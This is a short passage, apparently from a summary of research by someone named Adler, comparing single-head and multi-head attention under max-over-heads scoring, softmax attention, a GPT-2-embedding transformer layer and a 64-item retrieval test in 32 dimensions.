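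Adler's main model uses the highest score from any head, which ordinary attention doesn't do. Several heads still did better than one when he switched to softmax attention, and again in a full transformer layer that used GPT-2's token embeddings. Their advantage shrank when the vectors overlapped less. In a test where the layer also had to retrieve information about the partner, with 64 items in 32 dimensions, one head was competitive with several, and at some small total widths it did better than 16 very narrow heads.
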